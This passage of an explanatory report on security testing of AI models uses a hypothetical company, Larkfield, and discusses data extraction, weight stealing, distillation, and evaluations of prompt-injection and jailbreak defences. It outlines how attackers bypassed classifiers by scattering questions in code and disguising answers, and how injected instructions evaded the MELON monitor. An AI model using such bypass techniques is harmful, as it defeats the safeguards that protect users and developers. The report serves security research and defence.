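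Even a good result can mislead if members are rare. Consider the attack with 10% true positives and 0.1% false positives:

| Candidates | Members correctly flagged | Non-members wrongly flagged | Share of flagged records that are members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members | 100 | 1 | 99% |
| 1,000 members and 99,000 non-members | 100 | 99 | about 50% |

The last column shows the attack's precision. An attacker who has already narrowed the candidates to likely members can trust his results, but one who tests documents at random will be wrong about half of those he flags. A precision of 99% therefore means little unless the testers also report what share of the candidates were members.

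### Getting a model to recite its training data

Testers who control the training data can measure memorisation with planted strings, often called canaries. They invent a random nine-digit account number, insert it in the data a set number of times, train the model, and rank all one billion possible numbers by the probability the model gives them. A common measure is

exposure = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank of the planted string).

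If the planted number ranks first, its exposure is about 30 bits. A number that was not in the training data would on average rank near the middle, with an exposure of about 1 bit. Because the planted number exists nowhere else, a high rank is very unlikely to be due to chance. Testers plant some numbers once and others ten or a hundred times to learn how often a secret must appear before the model memorises it.

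For a finished model, testers use text that they know or suspect was in the training data. They typically supply the beginning of a passage and compare the model's continuation with the original. A match counts only if it is long enough to make coincidence unlikely. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier argument that hints in the prompt can inflate estimates of memorisation. For example, a model given an employee's name and a company's usual address format could work out her email address without having memorised it.

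*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes attempts to extract books from four commercial models, starting with the opening words of each book. From Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now several generations old, the researchers extracted nearly verbatim copies of two entire books still in copyright, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984*. More often they got at least part of the first chapter before the output drifted from the original. They tried only 14 books, usually with a single run per book, so their figures are loose lower limits on what the models had memorised. The researchers declined to rank the four models.

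A customer may be able to extract more by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. Some developers sell this as a service without releasing the weights. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on some of an author's books, then tested the models on one or two others by the same author, for a total of 81 test books. They prompted the models with plot summaries and collected 100 completions for each excerpt, because a model may produce a memorised passage only occasionally. For each book, they calculated the share of words that fell within at least one extracted passage.

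The fine-tuning caused the model to reproduce text from the test books verbatim. Refusal training can therefore leave memorised text in the model, and a customer allowed to fine-tune it may be able to extract that text. If Larkfield plans to sell fine-tuning as a service, it should repeat its extraction tests after fine-tuning.

These results are less informative about private data, because a famous novel may appear on thousands of web pages, while a customer's message probably appears once. But rarity does not guarantee safety. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* reviews earlier findings in which attackers with black-box access extracted hundreds of sequences, including rare and sensitive material. For Larkfield, canaries planted only once would be a more direct test of whether customers' messages leak than novels would.

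### Recovering actual parameters

In 2024, researchers showed that an ordinary customer could compute some of a commercial model's weights. At its last step, a language model multiplies a matrix W by g(p), a list of h internal numbers computed from the prompt p. The result, z = W · g(p), is a list of scores, one for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next.

Suppose a model has 100,000 possible tokens and its width, h, is 4,000. Each z contains 100,000 scores, all derived from only 4,000 numbers. If a tester collects complete score lists for different prompts, every new list after the first 4,000 will be a linear combination of earlier ones. The tester can find h by counting the lists collected before this happens, and can also calculate W from the same lists, up to a change of coordinates.

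*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes how to recover a model's full list of token scores, which no commercial interface known to the researchers returned. Some interfaces returned the log-probabilities of the few most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens. OpenAI allowed biases on up to 300 tokens at a time. A large bias pushes an unlikely token into the visible group, and the customer can then subtract the known bias. Many such requests reveal the full list.

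The attack recovers only one layer, not the many layers before it. It also depends on combining two features, so a provider can block it by calculating the reported probabilities before applying the bias, or by refusing requests that use both.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. A competitor can do the same with answers it collects as a customer, although most leading developers' terms forbid it. The student imitates the teacher but has its own weights and may have a different design, whereas an employee who steals the weight files has the model itself. Limits on outgoing traffic can slow that employee but do nothing to stop distillation, because the competitor trains on answers the company sells to it.

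To measure the risk before release, Larkfield could distil its own model (the teacher) into a student model, using a fixed number of exchanges. If the student's score on a coding test rises from 40% to 55%, and the teacher scores 80%, the student has closed 37.5% of the gap. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions similar experiments. Anthropic did not publish the scores, but it found that students could improve significantly on fewer exchanges than competitors had collected, and that some of the gains extended to dangerous biological or cyber skills even when the exchanges contained little about them.

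Most public evidence about real campaigns comes from the companies that say they were the victims. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June it told two US senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated 28.8 million more between 22 April and 5 June, through almost 25,000 accounts, as reported in Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. Anthropic's September report contains larger figures:

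| Accused company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | over 3,500 at the daily peak |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | 5,380 during one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | no figure |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 273 during one ten-day period |
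| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | over 1,500 |

The figures cannot be added together because they cover different periods, and Alibaba's June and September figures overlap. The companies also may not have trained on every exchange. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own. It says Moonshot saved at least some of those exchanges for training, so it is unclear how many of the 23 million Moonshot used.

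OpenAI made a smaller accusation. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* reports that the company counted up to 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, all using one technique to expose the model's hidden reasoning. It later found similar prompts from more than 15,000 users. Infobae's *OpenAI acusa a Moonshot AI de lanzar más de 10.000 ataques* (2026) reports that OpenAI linked a core group to Moonshot but could not determine whether everyone involved belonged to the same group. Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July, so the peak on 24 and 25 July came too late to contribute to that release, though activity from earlier in the month might have contributed.

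The NSA, CISA and the FBI support the general charge. MeriTalk reports that on 8 September the US agencies named six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax, and said they had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless the next day. According to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, its spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including in America. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) covered the June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*.

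The ministry's defence of distillation as a method does not address the alleged use of fake accounts and stolen payment cards. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders cannot check its attributions without the underlying logs. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers objected to the lack of evidence when the White House made a similar claim about Kimi K3 in July.

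Tests on the student model could provide independent evidence. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accusa Moonshot AI* describes a study that found certain passages of Claude's and GPT's reasoning up to about a million times easier to extract from Kimi K3 than from the closest comparable model. If this second-hand account is accurate, the result would be strong evidence that Moonshot had trained on such text, but it would not establish how Moonshot got it. Anthropic alleges that another company, SenseTime, bought transcripts of Claude conversations from data vendors, which a company can do without any Claude accounts.

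### How developers detect distillation

A single distillation request can look like ordinary work, so developers look for patterns across accounts. The signs Anthropic lists are enormous volumes of requests concentrated on a few skills, repetitive prompts, shared payment methods and synchronised timing. It traced accounts to particular companies through internet addresses and request metadata, and says some metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic also trains classifiers to recognise attempts to extract reasoning, shares indicators with other developers, and requires some suspicious customers to verify their identity.

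Like content filters, these methods can block harmless use. A legitimate company that sends a model 50,000 similar insurance claims also produces repetitive traffic on a narrow subject. Anthropic has published counts for the campaigns it caught, but not its miss and false-alarm rates.

Developers can also make the outputs less useful for training. For example, Anthropic now has Claude summarise its internal reasoning instead of showing it in full. Attackers have found ways round some of these protections. In one campaign, a developer tried more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, then used the few that worked in a larger attack.

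### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee about how much any one training record can affect the result of training. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one record, and let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

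A small ε means that training gives nearly the same range of results with or without the record. δ is a small allowance for exceptions. If the software implements the procedure correctly, the guarantee holds against every attack on the finished model, including ones nobody has invented yet.

Differential privacy limits membership inference because the true-positive rate can be at most e^ε times the false-positive rate, plus δ. With ε = 2 and a negligible δ, an attack with 0.1% false positives can identify at most 0.74% of members. With ε = 8, the limit exceeds 100%, so it guarantees no protection at that false-positive rate.

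To obtain the guarantee, developers usually change how the model learns from each example. They calculate how each example would adjust the weights, cap the size of that adjustment, and add random noise to the combined adjustments. This keeps any one record from leaving a clear trace, but also makes it harder for the model to learn facts that appear in only a few records. Developers can recover some accuracy by averaging over more examples at each step, which takes more computing power.

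*VaultGemma* (2025) introduced what was then the largest language model with public weights trained from the start with differential privacy. Tests detected no memorised text, exact or approximate. The model was less useful than models trained without differential privacy, and its developers said that a developer has to choose how to balance usefulness, privacy and computing cost.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If ten of Larkfield's training records concern the same customer, an ε of 2 for each record becomes an ε of 20 for all ten, which guarantees that customer almost no privacy. Differential privacy does not prevent distillation, because it hides individual records but leaves the model's general skills available to anyone who can query it.

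Membership tests remain useful even when a developer has a privacy proof, because they can expose mistakes in the software. If an attack has a true-positive rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the ratio between them is 100, which implies an ε of at least 4.6 if δ is negligible. If Larkfield had claimed an ε of 2 and its testers reliably measured those rates, they would know the claim was false.

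## How much does a passed test prove?

If Larkfield's testers make 300 attempts on the mail assistant and all fail, the measured attack success rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of success, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when p is about 1%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most 1%. When all n attempts fail, the 95% upper bound is roughly 3/n.

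If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). To be 95% confident that this attacker's chance is no more than 5%, testers would need to make about 5,800 attempts without a success, or 58 for every attempt the attacker makes.

This arithmetic treats attempts as random draws from the same pool for attackers and testers. But real attackers read each refusal and change the next message, so their chances improve as they go, and they can write messages unlike anything the testers tried. The 3/n bound covers only the kind of attack that was tested. Another 10,000 attempts of that kind would tighten the bound but would provide no more evidence about a new kind of attack.

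### Defences that passed their authors' tests

Researchers working on image classifiers learned this repeatedly. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial images. A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described defences with obfuscated gradients, which deprive an attack like PGD of a useful direction to follow. The adversarial images still exist, and an attacker who knows this can estimate the direction another way. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke more published defences with adaptive attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues write in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that most of the attacks in this history were variants of simple, known methods.

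Nasr and colleagues then tested 12 defences for language models, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Some defences add instructions that remind the model of the user's request. Others train the model on known attacks or put a separate detector in front of it. Two rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. One of these, MELON, runs an agent twice, the second time with a harmless request to summarise what its tools returned. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction for that action probably came from the tool output, not the user.

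All the attacks repeatedly scored and revised candidate texts, as in automated red teaming. The researchers used gradients, reinforcement learning (which trains an attacking model on its own successes), an evolutionary search run by a language model, and human attackers. Most of the prompt-injection tests used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a public set of simulated agent tasks. The table compares AgentDojo's standard fixed attack with the evolutionary search, which was allowed up to 800 queries per scenario.

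| Defence | Fixed attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack on GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The fixed attack failed against PIGuard in all 80 scenarios, which would put the attacker's true success rate below about 4% if they kept using that attack. But the search succeeded in 71% of scenarios. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never worked even with no defence, so that test could not have shown whether any of the defences helped.

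Some of the increase comes from the search having hundreds of tries, while the fixed attack was a single template. But on Gemini 2.5 Pro the search needed a median of only 13 to 46 queries, depending on the defence. The jailbreak defences did no better. Reinforcement-learning attacks succeeded 98% of the time against one and 100% against another.

The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Of the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the search program attacked, at least one contestant succeeded in all of them, while the program succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the contestants, since hundreds of them could attempt a scenario that the program attempted once. Of the three contestants who tried all 29, one beat the program, with 75%, and two did worse.

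A developer whose defence failed could fairly object that these attackers had unusual advantages. The search received the detectors' confidence scores, which an outsider would not normally see, and Nasr and colleagues assumed a large computing budget because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. Their contest suggests that a defence can make attacks harder even if it can be broken. In one scenario using Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without the MELON defence and 0.4% succeeded with it. However, attacks on other defences in the contest succeeded more often than attacks on the undefended version, so differences between the people who tried each version may explain part of any gap.

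### Defences tested since

Later tests have mostly had similar results. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that fixed attacks had low success rates against PIGuard, MELON and a third defence, but adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time. The 40 cases used for the adaptive attacks were chosen because they were vulnerable, so 50% is not an estimate of the success rate in ordinary use.

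*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations against an attacking model that spent hundreds of rounds trying to extract secrets the researchers had embedded in the system. Every configuration that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that succeeded was a simpler defence, a filter in ordinary application code that checked each response before the user saw it. It leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.02% per attack, this time against an attacker that adapted. But the task suited a filter because the developer knew exactly which secrets to look for, and nobody can write a comparable list of every dangerous answer about chemistry.

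Some defences for agents also work outside the model, by limiting what it can do. Nasr and colleagues left out a group of these, including one called CaMeL, which fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads any untrusted text. In most of their scenarios, hidden instructions could not change the plan, so the attack was bound to fail. But an agent with a fixed plan can't do tasks where the next step depends on what it reads. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) treats it as an open question whether defences outside the model survive a strong attacker who knows their rules, and proposes a standard test with such an attacker.

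A test result also depends on the strength of the attacking model. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), defending models resisted fewer attacks as the attackers became more capable, the strongest being Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A test result can therefore go out of date even if the defended system never changes. In a smaller experiment on the 80 scenarios that Nasr and colleagues used, an adaptive attacker broke 6 within 25 queries, compared with 2 for an existing attack tool.

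### Measuring the time to a break

If every defence eventually fails, a list of passes and failures can't show whether defences are improving. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) reports universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of malicious requests, in every system the institute had tested. But the effort needed to find them varied widely. For two models released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to break the safeguards against biological misuse on the earlier model and more than 7 hours on the later one. The 10-minute attack used a publicly known weakness, while the later model required a new jailbreak.

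The ratio of about 40 rests on one measurement per model, and luck plays a large part in how soon someone finds a weakness. If breaks arrive at random at a constant average rate, the times taken to break two equally strong systems would differ by a factor of 40 or more in about 1 comparison in 20. The second model was probably harder to break, but the true ratio could be far from 40.

The time a jailbreak takes also depends on the developer and the subject. In *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of the UK AI Security Institute's red team said that the latest models from some providers took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours. The institute attributed the differences mainly to how much effort each company put into its defences. The same model can also be much easier to jailbreak on subjects other than biology, because developers often build their extra filters for particular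 subjects.

There is no clear sign that the times have kept rising. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that in 2026 the UK AI Security Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated the safeguards. Six hours for cyber requests can't be compared directly with seven for biology, and the testers' tools had also changed. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes the team using a custom algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave instructions for making anthrax.

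Cost measures are useful because a developer can compare them with the attacker's budget in its threat model. If Larkfield is worried about someone with $50,000, and expert jailbreakers charge $200 an hour, that person can buy 250 hours of work. A safeguard that takes experts seven hours to break would not stop him, because breaking it would cost only $1,400. It might stop a novice, for whom the institute expects a similar attack to take far longer. But once one attacker has paid for a jailbreak, anyone he shares it with can use it for free until the developer fixes the weakness.

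### Layered classifiers

The most detailed public record of attack effort comes from Anthropic's tests of its Constitutional Classifiers. These filters are trained on synthetic examples that a model generates from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. The first version had one filter for inputs and another for outputs. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this version cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but required 23.7% more computation and increased refusals of harmless requests by 0.38%.

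Anthropic also paid outsiders to attack the filters. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions past a prototype. The Decoder (2025) reported that someone passed all eight levels of a later public demonstration, after participants had sent about 300,000 messages and spent some 3,700 hours. Anthropic says the bounty programme produced one universal jailbreak.

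*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers got round the first version of the classifiers. To get a harmful question past the input filter, they scattered it across harmless-looking pieces of computer code. To get an answer past the output filter, they had the model disguise it, for instance by calling chemicals food flavourings. The new version therefore checks each answer together with the question that produced it.

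The system screens conversations in two stages to save money. A probe, which is a simple formula applied to the model's internal computations, checks every conversation and passes about 5.5% to a more expensive classifier. The final score combines the two, which works better than combining two ordinary classifiers because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. The system refused 0.05% of requests in a month of real traffic.

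In the tests of successive versions, an attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer at least six of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| One filter for whole exchanges | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
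| Two-stage filter without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Two-stage filter with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

The last system's rate is about a quarter of the first's, but it is based on only one vulnerability. If the two systems were equally weak, the newer one would still do at least this well by chance about 15% of the time. The other arguments for it are its design, which closes known gaps, and its much lower cost.

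A test can find no universal jailbreak even when one exists, as happened with the two-stage filter without a probe. Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts and found none, which would imply a success rate of at most about 1 in 190,000 per attempt. But Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

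That effort is still evidence of protection. An estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system produced one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. At $200 an hour, those hours would cost about $347,000, roughly seven times the budget of Larkfield's attacker. However, the person who found the vulnerability needed only 30 hours, which an attacker who happened to hire that person could easily afford.

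Successful jailbreaks can also make a model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks that split up requests and disguised answers, and found that Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science exam fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. A success rate would count both attacks as complete successes. The difference between the two scores suggests that a better-designed attack might preserve more of the model's ability.

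### A mathematical guarantee for images

One method for image classifiers can rule out every attack within a limit, including attacks nobody has thought of. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes how to turn any classifier into a smoothed version. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, has the original classifier label them, and returns the most common label.

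Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability of the most common label and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's label cannot change as long as the attacker's alteration is smaller than

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. If σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels 90% of noisy copies "cat" and 10% "dog", R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64. An attacker could change one pixel value by 163 of 255 levels, or 100 values by 16 levels each, and the answer would still be "cat".

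The guarantee holds because altering the image only shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap. Even for the worst possible classifier, a shift of 0.3 would reduce the share of "cat" labels from 90% to about 75%. Reducing it to 50%, where "dog" could win, would take a shift of 0.64.

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so testers estimate it from a sample. If all 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, p_A is at least 99.7% with 95% confidence, by the same arithmetic as for failed attacks. Assuming independent draws is justified here because the defender generates the noise and the attacker cannot influence it.

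The certified limits are small. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct labels for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 19% at a radius of 2. The RobustBench limit allows every value in an image to change by 8 levels. Even for a small 32-by-32 colour image, that is an alteration of size 1.74, well outside the radius of 0.64 in the example. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes negative results about what smoothing can achieve and attempts to certify regions of other shapes.

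The proof that smoothing provides for images does not carry over to open-ended text, which has no equivalent of a limit on pixel changes. Adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence, and two requests for the same forbidden help may have no words in common. A guarantee covering every message within three changed words of a known attack would do little to stop an attacker who can write a different message. Smoothing also counts votes for a fixed set of labels, while a chatbot can give the same dangerous instructions in countless wordings. A developer could smooth a text filter that only answers "allow" or "block", but would still need a measure of distance that matched meaning.

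### When the attacker knows the defence or holds the weights

All these results depend on what the attacker knew and could access. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) proposes a defence that rewrites users' prompts. It distinguishes between an attacker who is unaware of the defence, one who knows that some defence is present, and one who knows the exact rule. Its experiments test the defence only against the unaware attacker, and it claims no robustness against one who knows the rule.

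Nasr and colleagues measured how much this knowledge can help an attacker. On one open model, their search beat MELON 76% of the time with no information about the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge of how it worked. The informed attacker wrote instructions that applied only when the agent was not summarising, so the second run looked innocent. An outsider could learn how MELON works from its published paper. At Larkfield, an employee who maintains the filters may know their rules, thresholds and recent misses, none of which the company publishes. If she can also run a copy of the filters privately, she can test thousands of messages before sending one to the real system, and the monitoring of customer accounts will record only the one she sends.

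Most of the test results do not apply to someone who has the model's weights. An engineer who copies Larkfield's weights can train the model to stop refusing requests and, as the UK AI Security Institute notes, run it without its separate monitors. The hours outsiders spent failing to jailbreak the public version are therefore no evidence that the safeguards would stop her.

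## How does testing continue after release, and who carries it out?

A pre-release test covers one version of a model, with one set of tools, against the attacks known at the time. Suppose Larkfield releases its mail assistant in March. By June, someone has published a new jailbreak, the company has updated the underlying model, and the assistant can read calendar invitations as well as email. Strangers can write invitations, so the attacker in Larkfield's threat model now has a second way to reach the assistant, which the March tests didn't cover. Some business customers may also have fine-tuned the model on their own documents. Fine-tuning can undo part of the refusal training, as it did when researchers fine-tuned commercial models and got them to recite books.

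### Regression tests and monitoring

A regression test repeats an earlier test after a change, to check that the change hasn't broken anything. Larkfield keeps its 40 imitation inboxes and 8,000 attempts, and runs them again whenever it alters the model, the filters, the standing instructions or the tools. In March, 120 attempts succeeded. If 160 succeed in June, the rate has risen from 1.5% to 2.0%, and if the attempts are independent, chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 2% of the time. A rise from 14 breached inboxes to 18 would be weak evidence by itself. The testers can still check which inboxes are newly vulnerable, and if all of those contain invitations, they can start by investigating how the system handles invitations.

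A fixed set of attacks becomes less informative over time, because developers fix the weaknesses it exposes and may train the model on the attacks. Larkfield can slow this by adding every new attack it sees in live use and by hiding part of the set from the staff who train the model.

Live use also has to be monitored for attacks that no tester thought of, and most alerts will be false. Larkfield's filter stops 10,000 harmless conversations a day. If another 200 a day are harmful, it also correctly flags 180 of them. Reading all 10,180 alerts at five minutes each would take 106 people a full working day.

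OpenAI uses AI to sort almost all initial security alerts about its own computer systems before an analyst sees them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026). Some detections trigger limited automatic responses, and people make the high-impact decisions. The sorting model also needs security testing, since an attacker may be able to write text that causes it to dismiss an alert.

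### One flaw, from report to retest

Say an outside researcher tells Larkfield that a calendar invitation can make the mail assistant forward a private message to a stranger. Larkfield would handle the report roughly like this:

1. Staff reproduce the flaw in a fresh copy of the system. The researcher's invitation works in 12 of 20 runs.
2. They switch off calendar reading for all customers, then search the logs for anyone who has already used the attack.
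3. They find the team responsible for the calendar tool and give it a deadline.
4. The team changes the assistant so that it must ask the user before it forwards anything, and checks that ordinary forwarding still works.
5. After the change goes live, someone outside the team attacks the live system again, with the original invitation and with new wordings.
6. Larkfield pays the researcher, publishes the flaw and adds the attack to its regression tests.

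OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes a comparable process for ordinary software flaws, which the company developed when more than 250 staff searched over 100 service areas for weaknesses. AI agents identified 37% of findings as duplicates and reproduced 19.5% on running software. After that check, the false-positive rate was 0.81%. A finding that fails to reproduce may still be real, because the test copy sometimes lacks a component needed to reproduce the flaw. Teams accepted 90.6% of the flaws assigned to them, and engineers later withdrew 0.53% of the fixes. OpenAI measured these figures itself, and it sells the coding agent that did the work.

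Follow-up checks at OpenAI found that some fixes merged into the code were not yet running on every machine. A tracking system can therefore list a flaw as fixed while attackers can still exploit it. OpenAI lists independent retests of live fixes as a benefit of its process, but in its detailed description it still calls part of that step "proposed".

Larkfield needs more runs to retest the fix than to confirm the flaw. Even if the invitation fails in all 20 runs after the fix, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is still about 14%.

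When a language model appears to leak private information, it can be hard to tell whether there was a flaw, because the model may have made the text up rather than taken it from a real person's records. Uzonyi (2026), in *URGENT*, reported that ChatGPT had leaked other users' personal and health information. Bugcrowd, where OpenAI takes such reports, lists this one as top priority, accepted and fixed, with a reward of $2,000. The account of what happened is Uzonyi's own.

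### What bounties pay for

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. OpenAI runs separate bounties for different kinds of flaw. Its security bounty covers technical vulnerabilities, and under a policy published in 2025, the company adds those reported by outsiders to the CVE list, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. In March 2026 it added a safety bounty for abuse and safety risks that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). For its biological misuse bounty, OpenAI selects participants from those who apply, and it has doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Anthropic also runs separate programmes for technical flaws and universal jailbreaks, and its jailbreak programme is by invitation only.

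The rules of a bounty determine what people look for. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, and that an attack that hijacks an agent must work at least half the time. The threshold keeps out flukes, which would otherwise take up a lot of staff time. But it also excludes an attack that works only 5% of the time, and a stranger who sent that attack in 100 emails, at almost no cost, would almost certainly succeed at least once.

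OpenAI raised its maximum security reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, when it published *Security on the path to AGI*, and increased its rewards again in November 2026. According to KultureGeek's *OpenAI s'allie à d'anciens cyber-agents du DOGE pour renforcer sa sécurité*, average rewards for medium, high and critical flaws have more than quadrupled, and an exceptional flaw can earn $100,000, or about $172,000 with bonuses. On these figures, the basic maximum has not changed since 2025, and most of the new money goes to less exceptional flaws. According to TechRadar's *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient*, the November announcement left out exact amounts.

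In the same announcement, OpenAI said it would bring in Cathedral Systems, a security company founded in 2026 by former staff of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting office. The Tribune's *OpenAI partners with security firms to strengthen AI-powered cyber defence* reports that Cathedral's researchers will join OpenAI's next internal security exercise, working with its teams and using its models to look for weaknesses and test existing protections. For the previous exercise, OpenAI assigned a quarter of its product engineers to find and fix flaws.

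### Two break-ins as tests of the companies

Cathedral had become known a few days earlier for breaking into Anthropic. Another security company, Hacktron AI, had broken into OpenAI in July. Each was working under its target's bounty programme and tested the company rather than its model.

Hacktron's three researchers began at OpenAI's public discussion forum, which runs on third-party software called Discourse. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts*, they took control of the forum's server by uploading a malformed profile picture that exploited an outdated image library. A mistake in OpenAI's single sign-on system, which lets one login open several services, then allowed them to take over employees' accounts. They used one of these accounts to reach the company's private code, submitted a harmless proposed change as proof,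 then stopped and reported their findings.

Claude Opus 5 wrote the code that exploited the image library, after an older Claude model had failed, and the researchers carried out the other steps by hand. They used a version of Claude with fewer restrictions, which Anthropic offers to approved security researchers. InfoCity's *Системы OpenAI были взломаны при помощи ИИ-моделей Anthropic* (2026) reports that the project took less than $3,000 in model fees and a few hours' work, spread over less than three days. Tom's Hardware instead reports that three days passed between the first finding and the final repair.

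OpenAI fixed its part within 14 hours of the report and paid $6,500. According to InfoCity, the payment covered only the sign-on mistake because the forum was outside the bounty's scope. OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks. It is less clear how much the researchers could have seen. Five people familiar with the company told Reuters, in a report carried by NDTV, that most of OpenAI's code was in the shared repository that Hacktron reached. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one does not contain model weights.

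Cathedral's researchers spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. They then used AI agents, which found a way in through business software that Anthropic buys from other companies in less than 12 hours. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, the agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages. Inc. Russia, citing the Washington Post, adds that some of the messages were about Anthropic's most advanced models.

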